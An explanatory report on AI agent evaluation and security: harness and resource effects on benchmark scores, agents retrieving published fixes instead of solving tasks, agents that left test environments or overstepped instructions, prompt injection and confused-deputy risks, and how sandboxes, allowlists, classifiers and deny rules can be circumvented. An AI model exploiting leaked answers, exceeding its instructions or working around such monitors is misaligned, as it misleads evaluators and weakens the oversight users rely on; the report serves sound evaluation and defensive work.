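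The harnesses also failed in different ways, whichever model they ran. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A buyer may reasonably care more about how a harness fails than about a few points of accuracy, because an assistant that stops is easier to supervise than one that wrongly reports success.

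Dan and colleagues ran a larger experiment on the 642 tasks that remained after their repairs. They tested three models with public weights under three harnesses (mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode). Across the harnesses, GLM-5.3's scores varied by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. The task explained 31.7 per cent of the variance in whether an agent succeeded, the model 2.65 per cent, the harness 0.29 per cent, and the interaction between model and harness 0.36 per cent. The remaining 65 per cent came from variation between runs on particular tasks.

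Token use again changed more than accuracy, at least for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million under all three harnesses.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also gives strong evidence against a general rule that the harness matters more than the model. Its statistical analysis covers many agent benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. However, the analysis has no interaction term, so it can't show whether some harnesses suit particular models. In the example with models A and B, it would show no difference between the models.

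### Do rankings survive a change of harness?

Someone choosing a model may care less about its exact score than about whether it would still come first under another harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated this in October for nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is close to 1 if two harnesses rank the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. When there are very many tasks, it simplifies to

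reliability = model component / (model component + interaction)

The reliability calculation leaves out the harness component, because a harness that adds 10 points to every model doesn't change their order. In the example with models A and B, reliability is 0 / (0 + 9) = 0. For Zhang and colleagues' nine scores it is roughly 0.24, although their experiment is too small for a precise figure.

Reliability ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so the estimates are rough. The 95 per cent intervals are 0.004 to 0.577 for the lowest figure and 0.631 to 0.947 for the highest.

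Hardy and colleagues compared how reliably a leaderboard ranks complete systems, each a model with a particular harness, with how reliably it ranks the models themselves. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. A leaderboard can therefore be very good for choosing a product but poor for choosing a model to build on.

Adding tasks does little to fix this. Suppose the model component is 4 and the interaction is 9. With a single harness, reliability can't rise above 4 / 13, or about 0.31, however many tasks there are. Testing each model under three harnesses divides the interaction by three and raises the limit to 4 / 7, or about 0.57. On the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1.

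Two harnesses with the same overall score may also solve different tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84 per cent probability that success on individual tasks varies more between harnesses than between models. When they pooled the benchmarks, neither the model nor the harness clearly had the larger overall effect.

Other evidence on rankings is mixed. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, in which changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the order of the agents stable. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules, and one model came first under one harness and last under another. However, the study's overall evidence for an interaction between model and harness fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

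### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of harnesses. Zhang and colleagues included one that lacked basic features, and the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 discards reasoning that OpenAI trained its models to keep. Dan and colleagues compared three working products. Anyone can make the harness component as large as they like by including a bad enough harness, so the result depends on which harnesses people would consider using.

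The same is true of the models. Applying Zhang and colleagues' calculation to Dan and colleagues' nine scores gives a ratio of about 0.2 instead of 7.8. Much of the variance across models comes from Inkling, which was clearly weaker than the other two. Without Inkling, the ratio rises to about 0.8, although the remaining differences are about the size of the sampling error.

High scores also leave less room for a harness to help. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 96 per cent of the tasks under nearly every harness. The gap between the best and worst harness grew from 7.5 points on the full set to about 22 on the 51 hardest tasks for Inkling, and from 1.7 to about 8 for Kimi K3. For GLM-5.3 it was only 2 points on the hardest tasks, so a lack of room for improvement can't fully explain why the choice of harness mattered so little.

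Task length is a less convincing explanation of the harness's effect than Zhang and colleagues' thesis would suggest. In their own experiment, 91 of the 100 tasks would take a person less than an hour. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks by design, yet the harness mattered less there. It probably matters more whether the harness discards information from the task that the agent will need later, as happened with Sol's reasoning about the games.

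A harness can also do so much of a task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result by itself. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left these decisions to the models and checked the records against the right answers, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two smaller models. The original tie is therefore no evidence that the models are equally capable, though it is useful to someone who only wants the records, because it means the cheapest option will do.

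It remains unclear whether the Binding Constraint Thesis can be tested fairly. Zhang and colleagues say it would be false if, on long tasks, scores varied more across models of comparable ability than across harnesses. But they have no independent test of comparable ability, and they acknowledge that the leaderboards they used to judge it already mix in the effects of harnesses. A defender could therefore dismiss any unwelcome result by saying that the models weren't comparable. Zhang and colleagues' practical demand, that every published score come with a "harness card", is easier to defend. The card would list the tools, the rules for shortening the history, the retries, the permissions and similar settings. Even the small effects that Dan and colleagues found are larger than some gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

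Researchers also disagree about whether the harness will matter less as models improve. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were less sensitive to it than the weaker Inkling, which supports the view that it will. But Opus 4.7 was the most sensitive Claude model on GAIA's harder questions, and Astra, one of the strongest models yet released, gained at least 36 points from a change of harness.

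## How memory, time and network access change test results

A test score can change even when the model and the harness stay the same. An agent installs software, runs programs and looks things up while it works, so a bigger machine, a longer time limit or an open internet connection can turn a failure into a success.

The execution environment can affect a score in three ways:

- It can add noise, for example when a machine crashes for reasons unrelated to the agent's work.
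- It can change what the test measures, by making some approaches possible and others impossible.
- It can leak the answer, so that the agent copies a solution instead of working one out.

### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

Most tests of coding agents run in containers, which share a machine and its operating system. The software that manages the containers gives each one a guaranteed allocation of memory, which it reserves in advance, and a hard limit, at which the operating system kills the container. A container can use more than its guaranteed allocation, up to the hard limit, if the machine has memory to spare.

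Suppose a task's specification recommends 2 gigabytes of memory. The agent uses 1.2 gigabytes for most of the run, but 2.3 for a couple of seconds while it installs a package. Two setups can both follow the recommendation and produce different results. If 2 gigabytes is both the guarantee and the limit, the system kills the container during the installation and the test records a failure. If the guarantee is 2 gigabytes and the limit is 6, the installation finishes.

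### Anthropic's six resource settings

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. According to its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), as many as 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system guaranteed each task its recommended resources but also capped it at that amount. The leaderboard ran on another company's sandboxes, which let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

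The company then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no cap at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. These are the results it gives for three of the settings:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
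| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. This had little effect on the score because most of the agents that crashed were not on track to solve the task anyway. Above three times, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the rise would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the rise to approaches that only work with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

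One of the tasks, `bn-fit-modify`, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some AI models begin by installing Python's standard data science packages. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory.

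Suppose model A installs the packages in 90 per cent of its runs and model B in 20 per cent, and that both succeed in 80 per cent of the runs that stay within the memory limit. With no limit, both score 80 per cent. If a tight limit kills every run that installs them, A scores 8 per cent and B scores 64. The limit changes the test from one of statistical programming to one of statistical programming with little memory, which may be exactly what someone who writes software for small devices needs.

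The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. The Terminal-Bench effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but the company hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guarantee and the limit separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount meets this condition. The condition is weak, though, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference of 2 points. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match.

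Benchmark designers have to decide whether a crash counts as a failure. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, excludes runs that an outside service interrupted but scores those in which the agent used too much memory. *AgentSLABench* (2026) sets explicit resource limits for each task. For example, an agent making stock decisions for a shop gets 180 seconds and 8 gigabytes, and the run fails if it exceeds either. Without rules like these, it is hard to say whether the agent or the evaluator caused a memory crash.

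### Time limits

Time limits can matter more than memory. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, ran out of time. The share was 68 per cent under Claude Code and 18 per cent under Google's Gemini CLI, although the two harnesses ran different sets of models.

At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. Allowing up to 32 times the normal time closed most of that gap, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it reduced a gap of 30 points to 5. Some of a harness's advantage in a comparison may therefore come from its speed. Several small models still levelled off well below the leaders when given more time.

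A time limit also makes the score depend on how quickly the model's server responds. Suppose an agent needs 60 steps, each with 20 seconds of waiting for the model and 10 seconds of running a command, so it finishes in 30 minutes. If the server is busy and each reply takes 40 seconds, the same steps take 50 minutes, and the agent fails if the limit is 45. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but hasn't measured the effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) adds that running several tasks on one machine splits its network bandwidth, so downloads take longer and leave less time for the work.

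When Gupta and colleagues at Amazon removed the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2, most scores rose by about 5 to 10 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 73.9 to 83.1 per cent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 41.6 to 43.4. Most of the gains came from a handful of tasks that kept running out of time. GPT-5.3 was about a point ahead of Opus 4.6 with the limits and 2.5 points behind without them. The choice of limits can therefore change which model appears to be first, although both gaps are within the margin of error and don't establish a reversal.

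Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, considers the environment's effect moderate compared with the harness's, and usually small unless the environment is broken or agents can exploit it on many tasks. The SWE-bench memory result fits that view, but the time-limit results fit it less well because part of a measured harness effect can disappear when agents get more time.

### Differences between identical runs

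Scores also vary when the same setup is run again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with public weights under two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

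Even at temperature zero, two runs can diverge because numerical calculations and tool results vary. In one such pair, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens on a task about Django, a Python web framework. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

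The number of runs needed to detect a real improvement depends on its size. For two systems whose scores have the same standard deviation σ from run to run, a standard approximation for the number of runs per system is

n ≈ 15.7 × σ² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the systems, and the constant gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The median σ in the study was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each system and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, whereas many published comparisons use one run of each.

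A memory limit, like a badly converted weights file, has the same effect in every run, so repeating the test doesn't average it out.

A test that relies on the network can also change over time. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found 28 tasks that needed repair. In 12 of these, a package, website or other outside service had changed since the benchmark's release. Some tasks also had resource limits so tight that even the reference solution could hit them. The repairs moved individual scores by up to 12 points and leaderboard positions by up to three places.

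### When the environment contains the answer

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the solutions are public. The solutions may also be inside the test container, because most projects record every change with a program called git, and a copy of that history can include the later fix.

In 2026, Cursor measured the effect of closing off these sources. The company sells a coding assistant and its own model, Composer 2.5, which compete with Anthropic's products. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor first had an AI agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. The agent found that Opus had looked up the fix on the web in 57 per cent of the attempts and had taken it from the project's history in 9 per cent. The agent classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as retrieving the fix.

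Cursor then replaced each project's history with a single entry and blocked network access, except to sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

Opus's score fell much less than the audit might suggest. If 63 per cent of its successes came from looking up the fix, they accounted for about 55 points of its score, yet it lost only 14. It could probably have solved around three-quarters of those bugs by itself. Retrieving an answer suggests that the test failed to measure a skill the model may still have.

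The leak also exaggerated progress between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open environment and 6.0 in the sealed one.

Cursor has an interest in casting doubt on rivals' scores, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as the company's CursorBench. But the score of Cursor's own model fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the result more believable. Cursor also used copies of the test environments from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later changes, so current versions may leak less.

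Gupta and colleagues tested the history leak alone, with web access off. Removing later changes from SWE-Bench Pro lowered Opus 4.6's score by 6.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.3, while most other models' scores hardly changed. Cursor had found a drop of less than one point for Opus 4.6. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, but the instructions given to the models may be part of it. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to consult the history before editing, it solved 66.8 per cent of the tasks, compared with 49.7 per cent in the sealed version.

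Looking at a project's history is an ordinary part of a programmer's job. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) therefore blames benchmarks that supply the fix along with the bug, and describes the agent's search as perfectly reasonable. A customer would be pleased if the same agent fixed their bug by finding an existing fix. The score misleads only people who want to know how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

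Restricting web access can also block pages an agent legitimately needs. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web retrieval but acknowledges that some bug reports link to such pages. *BixBench3* (2026), a biology benchmark, lets agents reach routine software sites freely but requires them to request anything else. A language model reviews these requests, refusing pages that could reveal the answer, such as the original research paper, and allowing documentation and general reference data.

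### How generous should a test of a dangerous capability be?

Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities often test models under generous conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents unrestricted internet access and turned off cyber safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Open access also let agents act outside their tests, as the title indicates.

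The case for generous limits is strong where resources are cheap. A failure caused by a container running out of memory is almost no evidence of safety, because a criminal who hits the same limit can rent a bigger machine. Time limits and single attempts can also lead evaluators to underestimate danger. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry freely, while the first is closer if each failed attempt might alert the victim.

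A test with generous resources can also overstate a threat. A high score after a day on a large server with expert-built tools is weak evidence of what an amateur could do with a laptop over a weekend. Some attacks have to run on the victim's equipment, where the attacker can't add memory or open network access. A strict test environment is more realistic in such cases.

The right setting therefore depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. Under Microsoft's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), evaluators should extrapolate the resources for elicitation to those available to the actors in its threat models. The review supports that link but recommends more detail about those resources. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that evaluators record the threat actor's technical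 skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before they run the test, which would at least stop them from choosing the profile after seeing the score.

Suppose a developer considers a success rate of 50 per cent on a cyber task unacceptably high, and a model scores 35 per cent when given a small machine and one hour, but 60 per cent when given a large machine and a day. The model is below the limit when used by a poorly equipped amateur but above it when used by an organised group, and an average of the two scores would not describe either case.

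More internet access can make a test less informative, so evaluators need to decide on it separately. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for the US standards agency NIST, describes tests on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string. Their review found three cases in which GPT-5 obtained a solution online and one in which o3 did. A published solution to an exercise wouldn't help an attacker break into a company whose systems nobody has broken into before. But if the concern is an attack that uses a known weakness with public instructions, an attacker could look those up too, so finding them is part of the capability. Evaluators can allow web access in both cases, as long as they block pages about the exercise itself when the concern is an attack with no published instructions.

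The choice is hardest for a developer who plans to publish a model's weights. Once they are published, the developer can't recall them or control the machines they run on, so a strict test is a poor basis for deciding whether to publish.

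## Permissions, authority and isolation

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control the machines that run the model, but someone who runs an agent on their own server controls that server. In the log-file example, the server's owner decides which account the coding assistant runs under, which folders it can change and which network addresses it can reach. These choices limit the damage a mistake can do, even if nobody knows how often the model makes mistakes.

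### Instructions, permissions, ability and effective access

When people say that an agent "can't" delete something, they may mean any of the following:

- Its instructions rule it out. The user asked the assistant to delete only log files older than 30 days.
- Its permissions rule it out, because software outside the model would refuse the operation. The user's account can delete any file in the application's folder, so in this case the permissions are much wider than the instructions.
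- It lacks the ability, because the model and harness would fail even if nothing stopped them. An assistant that can delete a database may be unable to repair one.
- The thing lies outside its effective access, which covers everything the agent can read or change, directly or through the services and people it can reach. If the folder contains a password for the backup service, the backups are within the agent's effective access.

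An agent may have permission to delete yesterday's logs even when doing so goes against its instructions. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported that their agents sometimes did more than asked while staying within their permissions. Agents also tend to look for another route after a refusal. This is useful if the task can be done without the refused file, but it can feel like overreach if the user objected to the action itself.

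An agent's lack of ability is poor protection. If an agent has permission to reconfigure a database but always gets the commands wrong, the database is safe only until someone installs a more capable model. The upgrade doesn't change any permissions, so nothing alerts the owner.

### How an operating system enforces a limit

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a program's attempts to use files, devices and other resources. The mechanism has to run on every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the reference monitor as the part of an operating system that enforces the access rules.

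A process is a running program with its own area of memory. The processor runs ordinary processes in a restricted mode in which they can't operate the disc or the network card directly. To use them, a process makes a system call, such as `unlink`, which passes control to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Every process runs under a user account, and any process it starts normally inherits that account, including one that runs a model-generated script. On Linux, each file and folder has an owner and a group, with separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. Suppose the log folder belongs to an account named `webapp`, and members of the group `staff` can read it but not write to it. A process running under `webapp` can delete logs, while one running under a staff member's account can list and read them but gets a "Permission denied" error if it tries to delete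 them. The administrator's account, root, bypasses most of these checks.

The kernel meets Anderson's first requirement fairly well, because processes have no other way to reach the disc. It does badly on the last, because Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, too many to test completely. A harness's own permission rules check a command before it starts but don't monitor what the program does afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

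### One request under three accounts

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. The principle applies to accidents as much as to attacks.

Suppose the application's folder holds the logs, customers' uploaded files and a configuration file with the database password. The model, the harness and the request are the same in each row below, and there is no sandbox or approval prompt.

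| Account | What the correct command does | Worst single mistake on the server | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only: can read the application's folder but change nothing | Finds the old logs but fails to delete any | Prints the database password, which goes to the model's provider in the next input | Change the password |
| Ordinary: owns the application's folder | Deletes the old logs | Deletes the whole folder, including the customers' files | Restore the folder from a backup |
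| Administrator | Deletes the old logs, whoever owns them | Deletes everything on the server, including other applications and any backups on attached discs | Rebuild the server from backups kept elsewhere, if there are any |

The model is the same in every row, so the chance of a wrong command is about the same and only the damage differs. An agent with a read-only account can still do harm, because a leaked password can do more damage than a deleted folder. The table also leaves out what the agent could do to the database with that password, which is much the same under all three accounts.

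The owner could do better than any of these by creating an account that can write only to the log folder. At worst, the agent could then delete all the logs, including recent ones. To protect recent logs, the owner could write a small program that deletes logs from one fixed folder and rejects any cutoff age below 30 days, run it under its own account, and give the agent permission only to start it. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder call this arrangement a protected subsystem, whose contents other programs can reach only through designated entry points. But an agent limited to this program can't repair `report.py` when the user asks it to the next day.

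### Containers, virtual machines, networks and credentials

Accounts separate people's files, but processes under different accounts still share one machine. A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the running programs and the network. All containers on a machine normally share its kernel, so one flaw in it may let a process escape its container. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the rest of the computer. To escape, a process would usually also need a flaw in the hypervisor, which offers fewer operations that could contain one than a full kernel does. Virtual machines usually need more memory than containers and take longer to start.

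Neither kind of isolation protects files that someone deliberately makes accessible from inside it. If the owner gives a virtual machine write access to the live log folder, a mistaken command run inside it can delete those logs.

Coding assistants often use a lighter sandbox that applies kernel restrictions to individual commands. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use a tool called bubblewrap for this. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the limits also cover programs a command starts, such as package managers and test runners.

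A network allowlist specifies the addresses that programs can contact. In Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox checks each requested host name against the list but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. If the list includes a site where anyone can publish a project, the proxy can't distinguish the user's project from a stranger's. OpenAI applies such a list to its staff's use of Codex, allowing the destinations it expects, blocking some others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

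Credentials are passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to another computer. That computer checks the credential, regardless of the file permissions on the user's machine. An account that can't change any local files can therefore delete everything in a cloud database if it can read a key that allows this. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer, including the usual locations of cloud and login keys, although users can block those folders. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts.

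### A small graph of services

An allowlist describes an agent's direct connections, but its effective access also depends on what those services are connected to. Suppose an agent can contact only a code repository and an issue tracker:

```
agent --> code repository --> build server --> live website --> customer database
agent --> issue tracker ----> maintainer
```

An arrow from X to Y means that X can cause a change in Y. The build server automatically publishes whatever code is in the repository, the website has a password for the database, and the maintainer acts on reports in the issue tracker. If V is the set of all these services and people, the agent's effective access is

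E = {v in V : a path of arrows leads from the agent to v}

The agent has two permitted connections, but E has six members. A faulty code change could damage the customer database even though the agent has no connection to it or password for it.

Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal's domain as the objects it can currently access *directly*, so their definition would include only the first two. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro use a graph of this kind to explain confinement. In the systems they describe, a program can pass on access only along existing connections, so a group of programs with no path to the rest of the graph can never gain one.

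E is an upper bound because each arrow carries only certain kinds of change. A build server that ran tests but published nothing would have no arrow to the website. If the owner instead requires the maintainer to approve every release, a path to the database remains, but it passes through the maintainer, who can refuse a release.

After the 2026 incidents in which agents left their test environments, Ziv Karliner, head of a security company, argued in SC Media that the security boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. His company sells this kind of protection, but the graph supports his point.

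### The defaults of two coding assistants

Codex relies mainly on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on the user's machine have no network access by default and can write only to the current workspace and temporary folders. Codex edits files and runs commands within those limits without asking, and requests approval to go beyond them. A few folders in the workspace remain read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.codex`, which can hold Codex's settings. If an agent could rewrite its own settings, the monitor would no longer be tamper-proof in Anderson's sense.

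Claude Code relies more on review. Anthropic now starts interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run. Most file reads, and edits in the working folder, skip this review, while most other shell commands and network requests go through it. Among other things, the classifier blocks by default:

- the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session
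- changes to live production systems
- transfers of sensitive data to outside addresses

Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Users can also choose Manual mode, which asks before most edits, shell commands and network requests. When the optional sandbox is on, the operating system lets shell commands write only to the working folder by default, and the list of permitted network addresses starts empty.

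The two products would therefore treat the log-file command differently. If the application's folder is under version control, which keeps a history of its files, Codex recommends settings that would let the command run without a prompt. In an unversioned folder, Codex recommends read-only access, so it would have to ask for approval. It would also have to ask if the logs were outside the workspace.

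In Claude Code's Manual mode, the command triggers a permission prompt by default. It runs without one if the user has set the sandbox to approve commands run inside it, or has added a hook that allows this command. A general rule allowing `find` doesn't cover it, because Claude Code's rules, unlike the simple sample filter Anthropic offers developers, treat `find` with `-delete` as a command that removes files. The outcome is less predictable in auto mode. The classifier normally allows file operations in the working folder but blocks actions that would irreversibly destroy older files. It would probably allow this deletion because the user asked for it. If the logs were in a shared temporary folder, the classifier would by default block a deletion that selects files by age.

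Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Claude Code follows this principle by blocking an action when the classifier returns no verdict. It departs from the principle when the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, since by default it shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start instead.

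### The confused deputy

Permissions can fail even when every check works as designed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write to files there, and the same directory held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to do so, even though the customer presumably did not.

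Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote the statistics on the company's authority and the debugging output on the customer's, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority applied to which file. Checking file names didn't solve this, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories, and any list of sensitive files would have needed constant updating. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

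Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file instead of a file name. A customer without a ticket for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to it, and the compiler would use a separate ticket to write its statistics.

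Most operating systems use access control lists instead, which record for each object who may use it. Miller and colleagues picture both methods as a table with users or programs in the rows and objects in the columns. An access control list is a column of this table, and a list of capabilities is a row. The two methods work differently, even though they may appear to hold the same information. Under an access control list, a program names a file and the system then checks whether the program may use it. With a capability, naming the file and proving the right to use it are a single step. Access control lists also usually give rights to whole user accounts, while capability systems can give different rights to each running program. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved formally that the two methods are fundamentally different, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused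 deputy attacks*.

Ordinary Unix systems already have something similar to capabilities in file descriptors, the numbers that a process uses to refer to open files. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, use them to solve Hardy's problem. A separate launcher program opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler, so the compiler doesn't need the right to open files by name on the customer's behalf.

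### Injected instructions

An AI agent is in a similar position to the compiler whenever it reads text that its user didn't write. The security company Semgrep's post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will create confused-deputy problems at superhuman rates and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

Suppose the assistant has to read some logs to carry out the log-file request, and one line contains an instruction to the assistant that came from a visitor to the website. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The harness adds the line to the model's input as part of a tool result, so the model receives it as tokens, just like the user's request. Markers show where each piece of text came from, and developers train models to give priority to the user, but nothing in the model's computation guarantees that it will. If the model follows the injected line, the resulting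 tool call runs with the user's permissions, which the visitor never had.

This is harder to prevent than Hardy's case. The compiler took only a file name from the customer, and fixed code determined what happened to the file. A language model can take an entire task from the text it reads. Capabilities would reduce the damage, because an agent with a ticket for the log folder alone couldn't reach the billing records. But it could still delete the wrong logs, and a valid ticket doesn't show whether the user or the visitor wanted the deletion.

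Defences against injected instructions try to separate untrusted text from authority. A harness can give unfamiliar pages to a sub-agent that has no credentials or write access, and accept only a short answer in a fixed format from it. By default, Codex searches a stored index of web results instead of live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injected instructions but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

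Claude Code guards against injection by leaving out tool results when it sends an action to its classifier, so text on a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans incoming results for suspicious content. If the main model is misled anyway, the account, the sandbox and the network allowlist still limit what it can do.

### Why a sentence in the prompt is not a permission

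The server's owner might add "never delete anything outside the logs folder" to the assistant's standing instructions. This probably makes a wrong deletion less likely, but the operating system would still carry it out if the assistant attempted it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instructions affect what Claude tries to do, while the harness enforces the permission rules. Similarly, telling a model that it is the administrator doesn't give it an administrator's rights.

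Auto mode blurs this distinction because the classifier reads the conversation. If the user says "don't push", meaning that Claude shouldn't upload code to the shared repository, the classifier blocks any attempt to do so. But Claude Code doesn't store the instruction as a rule. In a long session, the harness may replace the message with a summary that omits the instruction, and the classifier then can't enforce it. To guarantee that an action is blocked, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching actions in every mode.

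A deny rule for shell commands compares text, so a program it blocks can often still be run by writing the command differently. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox when a limit has to hold however the command is written. In Karliner's example, an agent that reconciles invoices may read the accounts and propose corrections, but changing a supplier's bank details should need separate authorisation, enforced by the tools and credentials and not just by the prompt.

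### The cost of narrow permissions

If least privilege were free, everyone would use it. In practice, narrow permissions block useful work, and people find ways around them.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that inside OpenAI, Codex's default settings often made ordinary network requests and simple scripts wait for approval, which made long background tasks impractical. Some users switched to full access, which removes the sandbox. A sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost anything. One rule the researchers found always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

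*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found the same behaviour among the public. It examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action.

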